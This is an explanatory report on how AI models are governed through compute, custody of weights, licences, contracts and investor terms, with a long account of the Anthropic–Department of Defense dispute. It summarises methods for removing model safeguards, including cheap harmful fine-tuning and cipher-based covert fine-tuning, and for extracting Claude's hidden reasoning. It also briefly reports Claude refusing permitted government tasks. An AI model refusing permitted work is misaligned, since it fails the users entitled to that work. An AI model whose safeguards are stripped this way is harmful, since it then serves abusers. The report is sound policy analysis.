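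A fingerprint of the program is not enough to prove how a model was trained. Under one proposal, the chips would save a copy of the weights at intervals and record the order in which the model received its data. An inspector would choose a short stretch of training, repeat it from the saved copy, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. The inspector would need a trusted cluster and access to sensitive material. The method would not detect a second model that the developer trained on undeclared chips.

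The table sets Ansari's ratings beside what companies already sell or use.

| Method | Ansari's rating | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Standard at cloud providers |
| Recognising training from usage patterns | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion | Tools that providers use to manage their systems |
| Know-your-customer checks | Near-term | Ordinary account checks; ownership checks under the November 2026 rule |
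| Cutting off an account | Currently deployable | Routine |
| Location checks | Near-term in software; research needed for tamper-resistant hardware | Protected keys on H100s; Nvidia's optional software |
| Usage metering | Requires research and development | Counters for finding faults |
| Time-limited permissions | Requires research and development | Paid feature unlocking on some Intel processors |
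| Attested records of a workload | Requires research and development | Proof that a chip and its built-in software are genuine |

The methods available now mostly depend on a cooperative provider, while those that could restrain an uncooperative owner still need years of work. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Chips already in data centres would keep working without it. Chipmakers could probably introduce such features most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but that may change as China builds its own chip industry.

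In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining computation caps, offline permissions and a register of chips into a system that could halt dangerous training worldwide. They acknowledge that the hardware is not ready and that governments have not agreed to use it. Ansari argues that imperfect protection would be enough if cheating cost companies more than compliance and a state that tampered with its chips left evidence for inspectors.

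### When the provider is the developer or its investor

Google and Meta can train models in their own data centres, so no outside company checks their identity or counts their chip-hours. Heim and colleagues would apply the same record-keeping duties to internal use. Biden's AI order moved toward this by requiring companies to report the location of very large clusters, but its threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The 30,000-chip cluster in the example would have been well below it, even though it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in just over three months.

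A regulator would also need to check a company's reports about itself, and could do so by comparing them with chip purchases and electricity bills. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 30,000 H100s would use around 42 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. But inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone, so they would sometimes have to visit. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

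Renting out chips creates a different conflict of interest when the provider partly owns its customer. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Leaving aside any rights these shares carry, a provider that cuts off such a customer loses rent and reduces the value of its own investment, so it has a strong incentive to accept a reassuring explanation. Microsoft's action against the Israeli unit is weak evidence of what it would do to OpenAI, whose success affects Microsoft's own products.

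Providers may also be too strict. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, so a long investigation into a large order could delay a rival's next model. A regulator could reduce both risks by setting out in advance what triggers a check, when the provider must report it and how a customer can appeal. The regulator should also receive the usage figures directly, since a provider with money at stake is a poor judge of whether they look suspicious. Egan and Heim recommend government spot checks and suggest rewards for employees who report violations, as in banking.

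### What customers would have to reveal

Most of the scheme uses information that customers already give their providers. It adds fairly little intrusion on privacy if it covers only a few companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on compute. The much broader January 2024 proposal would have required US cloud companies to check the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Heim and colleagues note criticism that checks on this scale would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and drive customers to foreign competitors.

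Large developers also have commercial secrets to protect. A rival could make a good estimate of the next model's size from the number of chips and the length of a run, and detailed measurements of traffic between chips might reveal something about its design. Regulators could reasonably ask for chip-hours and the type of work first, and request more only if this information conflicted with the customer's declaration. Training split between providers could stay below a threshold that each applies separately, so providers would need a way to compare usage totals within the limits of antitrust and privacy law.

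A training customer is usually one identifiable company with a long contract, whereas a popular model, once deployed, receives enormous numbers of small requests, many from automated programs. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes much more on users' privacy than monitoring a training run. The company hosting the model is better placed than the chip provider to check those users, because it already handles their accounts and requests.

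## Deciding who may deploy or fine-tune the finished model

After training, control over a model depends largely on who holds its weights. A company that serves a model from its own or rented servers can close a customer's account within minutes. If the customer has a copy of the weights, the company usually has to rely on a contract.

### Where the weights are kept

Developers host most of the strongest models themselves. Anthropic, for example, decides who gets a Claude account, which uses to allow and when to withdraw a model. It does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

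A supplier of compute can also host the model. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer the laboratory had moved to a classified network. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the agreement, which also involves Microsoft, as a way to make one of OpenAI's reasoning models available to them.

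The announcements do not specify who may fine-tune the model or what happens if OpenAI objects to a use. In practice, the laboratory controls the accounts and the machine, and OpenAI presumably cannot read classified requests or switch the model off remotely. OpenAI has more influence over upgrades, and the laboratory would soon want a newer model because OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the announcement.

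A data holder can also host the model, as NHS England did with Foresight.

Under shared custody, no party could release or run the model alone. One method is to encrypt the weights and split the key. Suppose the key is 42. A program draws the line y = 42 + 7x, gives the developer the point (1, 49) and gives a government agency the point (2, 56). Many lines pass through either point, but only one passes through both, and its value at x = 0 is the key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. They can also require more parties to combine their shares, such as any three of five.

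Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are in storage. Chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so a dishonest host could copy them unless the hardware prevented it. The developer also has a complete copy when training ends, and the other parties would have to trust the developer to delete it.

Shared custody of frontier models between independent organisations appears to exist only as a proposal, and the nearest working arrangements are weaker. In 2025 Anthropic began requiring two people to authorise access to its most sensitive weights, but both work for Anthropic. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs in customers' own data centres, on protected hardware meant to stop them from copying the weights. The customer can turn the machine off, but neither Google nor the customer needs the other's consent for each use.

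A developer that publishes its weights gives up control over who runs them. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in 2026, setting off the policy debate described in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). A cloud company can still refuse to serve Kimi K3 to its customers, and a government can restrict the model's use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that US measures include procurement bans but no general ban.

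| Custody | Who can refuse a deployment | Who can allow fine-tuning | Who can withdraw access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts | Developer | Developer | Developer; its compute provider, by stopping the machines | Claude |
| Supplier hosts | Supplier; developer, before handing over the weights | Depends on the contract; supplier has physical control | Supplier | o3 on Venado; Foresight |
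| Shared custody | Any party whose share is essential | The parties jointly | Any such party, if each restart needs its share | Proposal only for frontier models |
| Published weights | Each host, for its own service | Anyone with a copy | Nobody, for existing copies | Kimi K3 |

### Fine-tuning on the host's machines

A host can let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads sample questions with good answers, and the host screens them, trains the model and may test the result before making it available. The customer then uses the tuned model through an account. The host can keep the samples, log later requests and delete the tuned version if the customer breaks the rules.

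Many services keep the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter. If W is a matrix of weights, the tuned model uses

W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are much thinner matrices. A square matrix with 8,192 rows contains about 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The host can therefore store thousands of customers' versions cheaply and remove any one of them without affecting the rest.

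Harmful fine-tuning is hard to screen for. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. A filter might catch openly harmful examples, but in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues first taught GPT-4 a cipher and then trained it on harmful material written in that cipher. Each example looked harmless to the screening tools, and the tuned model followed harmful instructions written in the cipher 99% of the time.

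These experiments are old, and hosts have probably improved their defences since. The customer also has to keep sending requests to the host's servers, which gives the host more chances to notice. A stream of encoded text would itself look suspicious.

Someone who downloads the weights can bypass these controls. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with one GPU and a budget of under $200. The modified model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

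Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, and larger models might learn the filtered material faster. Even so, a data holder that withholds such text from training may limit an open-weight model more than any condition on its later use would.

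### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

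For the 400-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is

(3.6 × 10^25) / 3 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company training all the parameters would reach it after

(1.2 × 10^25) / (6 × 4 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^12 tokens, or 5 trillion.

On H100s at 40% of their peak speed, that would take about 8.4 million chip-hours and cost roughly $17 million at $2 per chip-hour. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use less than 0.01% of the original training compute.

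If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. One third of Grok 4's estimated training compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the fixed threshold for systemic-risk models. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore leave companies that build on its model with a much stricter threshold.

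A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

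The compute threshold is a poor measure of danger, since removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. The broader test of a significant change in systemic risk might cover the removal of safeguards, but the FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and mentions only the one-third compute threshold. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently reach that threshold. With hosted fine-tuning, whoever controls the weights may also count as the modifier, so the host could be responsible for a version its customer designed.

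A different rule applies to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that if a company changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the company becomes the system's provider, regardless of how much compute it used. It is less clear whether this rule applies when personnel staff merely use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Most of the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

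### Licences on published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights but attach conditions. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022 after training it on a French public supercomputer. Its licence forbids uses including giving medical advice, impersonating people and making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. The licence also requires anyone who passes on BLOOM or a model derived from it, including one distilled from BLOOM's outputs, to impose the same restrictions.

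Meta's Llama licences combine limits on harmful uses with commercial terms. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. The Llama 3 licence forbids using the model's outputs to improve other language models, but the Llama 3.1 licence allows this if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that limits the number of users does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, but a licence can still qualify if it proportionately restricts uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

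Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that courts would enforce most of these terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they argue that copyright probably does not protect weights, because an automated process produces them and US copyright requires a human author. Without copyright, a developer may have nothing to license. It could still sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who had agreed to the terms. US courts might also reject the claim if the contract in effect created a private form of copyright.

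Researchers found no developer that had sought damages or a court order over a breach of a model's terms of use, although some had suspended accounts. Meta did send takedown notices in 2023 after the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked, and GitHub removed material in response. The notices relied on a copyright claim that no court tested. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back.

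Supporters see behavioural-use licences as a supplement to legislation, which is slow and differs from country to country. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Danish Contractor and colleagues, 2022) proposed such licences, and Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted about 40,000 software and model repositories using them by the end of 2023. A licence can influence a company even if nobody sues, because the company's lawyers, customers and insurers may insist that it comply. Requiring users to click to accept the terms before a download also makes a contract claim easier to prove.

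Licences probably influence companies with assets and reputations to protect. They offer little protection against an anonymous user or a foreign army, who can get the model from someone else without accepting the licence. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses are unlawful, because those laws would apply to everyone within a country's jurisdiction. They also worry that broad private terms discourage safety research and competition.

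### Bans on training with a model's answers

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. A single prompt reveals little about how the customer will use the answer, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. A typical pattern is tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. Anthropic then tries to identify who is behind the accounts from their IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata.

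Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had used this metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also caught MiniMax, a Chinese developer, training a model on Claude's answers before that model was released. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Closing accounts did not stop the practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that when the company banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. The report attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the total Anthropic had reported for three laboratories in February. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had sent requests from some of its own customers to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

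These figures come from a competitor of the accused companies, and they do not measure how much the new models gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. Distillation can help a laboratory catch up quickly in a skill it cannot yet train itself, but much of the traffic is used only to clean or refine existing data.

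The most valuable material is Claude's reasoning, which it writes before answering. Anthropic normally returns a coded reference to the full reasoning instead of the text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Anthropic responded with a change it calls "preserved thinking", which Zhou says restricts users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic warned developers that some legitimate software would need adjusting.

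Early results suggest that Anthropic's newer safeguards have had more effect than the account bans. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports the company's October estimate that the safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Anthropic said its classifiers could wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still affect many people on a very popular service.

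The US security agencies' September advisory suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Anthropic had already apologised in June for invisible safeguards in its Fable 5 model and made them visible (Willison, 2026).

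None of these defences stops a laboratory from buying transcripts from someone else. Resellers of access to Claude often save their users' conversations without permission. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks. Anthropic's terms do not bind the buyer either. Henderson and Lemley think bans on building rival models would be even less likely to hold up in court than limits on harmful use.

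Governments mostly responded with warnings. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling US models on an industrial scale, and promised to share information with US AI companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare called the promised measures underwhelming. The State Department sent a cable telling diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. China's commerce ministry rejected the US allegations as "groundless and legally unsound".

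Zhou reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any of the accused companies on its trade restriction list over distillation. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass a bill on the subject, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

### Whether the developer or the deployer has the last word

A bank or hospital that deploys a hosted model may disagree with the developer about what the model should do. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the deploying organisation should normally decide whether an AI agent may take a particular action. For example, when an agent is about to change a company's payment system, the developer sees only a command, while the company knows whether a manager approved the change, how to reverse it and who will pay if it fails.

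The argument for giving the developer control is that it knows more about the model. It may be the first to discover that a new version can help design a pathogen, which a customer that sees only its own requests could easily miss. Wang accepts that developers should therefore be able to block a dangerous release or restrict a dangerous capability, but would leave ordinary business decisions to the deployer. He is not neutral, because he is also promoting a system that records and approves agents' actions for deployers.

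Public frameworks partly support this division. Wang finds that the EU puts more responsibility on the developer but still makes deployers responsible for human oversight, while the frameworks from Singapore and NIST, the US standards agency, put more responsibility on the organisation using the system. None of them gives the developer final authority over every action.

Wang's argument that the deployer should decide because it faces the consequences is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. A company that breaks its own payment system suffers much of the harm itself. When a police force uses a model for surveillance, the harm falls on the people it watches, so the argument makes little sense there. Disputes over military use terms raise the same difficulty. The developer is not obviously the right judge either, since it is a private company with customers to keep. A law forbidding the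 use would settle the matter with more legitimacy than the preference of either the deployer or the developer.

In practice, whoever holds the weights often prevails. Los Alamos can probably run o3 for a purpose OpenAI dislikes, at least until the lab needs an upgrade, and users of Kimi K3 need nobody's approval. Even a developer that hosts its own model can refuse only the uses it recognises. Moonshot secretly forwarded requests to Claude, including one from a user whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military. The user wanted help analysing camera footage of one person's movements, and neither they nor Anthropic knew at the time that Claude was helping them.

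## Purchasing, investment and company charters as levers

A customer that buys enough can set terms for a model without supplying any data or chips. It can write permitted uses into the contract, buy only from suppliers that meet its rules, or threaten to stop buying. Investors can also set conditions for funding a company, and officials who supervise its legal structure can set conditions for giving their consent.

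### How a large customer sets terms

The US federal government applies its eligibility rules before it signs a contract. The Department of Defense, for example, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. Most of these rules concern security, but a July 2025 executive order from President Trump covers model behaviour, requiring agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because a model fails to meet these standards, the supplier must pay for removing the model.

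Developers usually write the usage policy and customers accept it, but a very large customer can set the terms instead. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause prevents the supplier from forbidding any use that the law allows. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, proposed a similar clause.

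A customer can enforce its terms by taking its business elsewhere. A government can also bar other companies from using a supplier in their government work, as the defence department tried to do with Anthropic.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Department staff used a version called Claude Gov, under a looser usage policy than commercial customers get. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could choose a target and launch a strike on its own.

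Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with Americans' data. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

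He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both allowed a phase-out of up to six months. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes.

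The direct contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the pressure therefore came from the threat to its other customers. The Justice Department's lawyers described a much narrower ban in court, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Department of War separately told them not to.

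### The two sides' arguments

The department set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and had demanded a role in approving operations. He also complained that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations and had become hostile in the press.

Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. The weights do not change on their own, and a new version replaces the old one only after the department and its cloud providers test it. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The "approval role" apparently referred to an offer to consider exceptions to the two limits if the department called.

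The government dropped the argument about live access and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Testing can't fully rule this out, since nobody can find a hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights. But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining difference was whether the department trusted Anthropic. Michael's memo is hard to take at face value, because he emailed Amodei two days after writing it that they were "very close" to a deal.

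The department had a better argument about control. Joel Thayer, who supported the government in court, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the uncertainty arises when a supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander can't easily plan around a contract term whose meaning the supplier might dispute during an operation. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude on unrelated work.

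### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because Congress sends disputes under one of the statutes straight to an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit.

| | Section 3252, for defence procurement | Section 4713, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the department can exclude | Suppliers of its national security systems | Suppliers and subcontractors for its information technology |
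| Ruling | Unlawful (Judge Rita Lin, 27 August 2026) | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, two to one) |
| Position in late November 2026 | Set aside | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Lin found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism of the government, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found no sign that the department had considered less drastic measures, which the statute requires it to do. Her ruling also covers Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's wider boycott. It leaves the department free to choose another supplier and end its contracts lawfully.

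In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit treated the dispute as contractual. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on AI regulation. He also relied on the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users.

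Judge Lin's order describes one such case differently. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. So the refusals are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war, but they show that a supplier's training choices can affect a customer's work even when the contract allows the task.

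Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, having already criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Critics of the majority focus on how it read the statute, which defines the risk as someone sabotaging a product, introducing unwanted functions or "otherwise" manipulating it. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the judges took key meanings from a dictionary although Congress's wording points to a different kind of threat. If openly declaring a limit counts as manipulation, most software suppliers with a usage policy could be at risk. CCIA, an industry association, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

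Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

### What exclusion changed

The exclusion did not lead Anthropic to retrain Claude for the department or give up the two limits, and companies and most other agencies could still buy it. The General Services Administration extended an offer of Claude at $1 per user until 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). A separate order against Anthropic's models, in June 2026, came under export controls.

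The US Defense Department had planned to stop using Claude by the end of August. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that it stopped only around the beginning of October because Claude was built into so many systems. One was Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs and analysts use to sort intelligence. The department expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI instead. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials were already deploying frontier models tuned for military use in September.

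Contractors may go further than the designation requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider dropping Anthropic's products completely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). A contractor with a large defence business and little need for Claude would probably drop them to be safe.

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Other developers that get much of their revenue from the government, or hope to, now have a stronger reason to accept an "all lawful uses" clause. The exclusion may therefore influence future contracts more than it influenced Anthropic, which had enough other customers to refuse.

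### Whether the Defense Production Act could compel a model

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and has to renew most of it periodically. Its main power lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, known as "rated orders", and to fill them before other orders. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Other parts of the act let the government finance new production and demand information from industry. President Biden used the information power in 2023 to require reports on large training runs.

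The US government has mostly used its power to prioritise its own orders under the Defense Production Act to get ordinary products faster. In 2020, for example, Trump used the act to make General Motors accept and prioritise orders for ventilators. An order to supply Claude Gov to the government before serving other customers would be fairly close to that precedent. Hegseth's threat went further, though it could be read in two ways.

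He might have ordered Anthropic to supply the existing model without its usage policy. This would have needed no engineering, since the two limits were only contractual. But the act's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the phrase refers to matters such as price and payment, and that the Commerce Department may direct a supplier to accept an order anyway.

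He might instead have ordered Anthropic to train a version of Claude without its built-in refusals. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and an unrestricted Claude would arguably be such an item. The government could reply that the act defines services broadly, to include work on developing critical technology. Anthropic would no doubt also argue that the values it trains into a model are a form of expression, so the First Amendment bars the government from dictating them. No court has decided these questions. The case for compelling delivery of an existing model looks much stronger than the case for compelling a new training run.

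Hegseth never carried out the threat. Judge Lin pointed out that it conflicted with his other threat, because using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security instead of a danger to it. Carrying it out would also have been difficult in practice, because a department that feared Anthropic would tamper with a model could hardly rely on the company to retrain one against its will.

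### What Microsoft obtained from OpenAI

An investor can ask for rights in a model before it exists. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and committed around $13 billion over the following years. In return it received a licence to OpenAI's technology, a share of its revenue and the exclusive right to provide its cloud computing.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models unusually excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when a system qualified, so it could in theory end its largest investor's access to new models by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI bargaining power, but it also made a lawsuit likely, because the definition was vague and billions of dollars depended on it.

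The two companies rewrote the deal in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, and again in April 2026.

| | Earlier terms | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2030, excluding AGI | To 2032, including models developed after AGI | To 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Effect of an AGI declaration | The board's decision ends key rights | An independent panel must verify it; some rights then end | No longer affects the revenue share |
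| Where OpenAI gets compute | Microsoft only; from January 2025, Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | Anywhere, but OpenAI commits to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | Microsoft remains the primary provider |
| Where OpenAI sells access for developers | Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft's cloud, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap on the total |

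The October 2025 terms also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. An investor's contract can therefore affect whether a developer publishes a model, even when no law addresses it. Microsoft accepted compute limits that would apply if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before the panel had verified that AGI existed.

Microsoft's strongest right is its licence, because it can keep using the licensed models until 2032 even if the two companies fall out, whereas a cloud provider's influence ends when the customer leaves. Microsoft cannot decide what OpenAI trains next. It held a stake of about 27% after the restructuring, and OpenAI has been steadily negotiating its way out of the exclusive terms as its other sources of money and compute have grown.

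Companies can also break private safety conditions without the public knowing. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to approve major deployments. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The public learned of the test from a former OpenAI employee about a year and a half after it happened.

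### The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI

OpenAI started as a charity, and US states supervise charities' assets. Its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have gone to court to block its 2025 plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public mission as well as profit. In October 2025, both agreed not to oppose the plan in return for written commitments.

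The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general get advance notice of major governance changes.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can stop a model's release even if the company's normal rules would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board. Neither attorney general can stop a release directly. If they thought a model the committee had approved was dangerous, they would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had broken its commitments or its duties as a charity.

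The committee's independence is limited. At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, although OpenAI promised to appoint at least one more Foundation director who did not within a year. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. The terms bind OpenAI but not Microsoft, which has its own licence to the models.

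This kind of control also depends on how a company happened to be set up. The attorneys general had power over OpenAI because it was a charity that wanted to change its structure. Google and Meta have never been charities, so state officials could not use that power to get the same terms from them.

### Minority stakes and veto shares

Governments can also buy a stake in a company without nationalising it. Two US deals in 2025 show that the size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives.

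In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised. The government received no board seat and no special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so the shares give it almost no say in how Intel operates. It also received warrants to buy another 5% if Intel ever gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from doing so.

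The government obtained more control over US Steel without investing any money. It approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025 on condition that the government receive a single "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters, transferring production abroad and closing some plants. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The company reversed the decision after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it that the government would use its veto.

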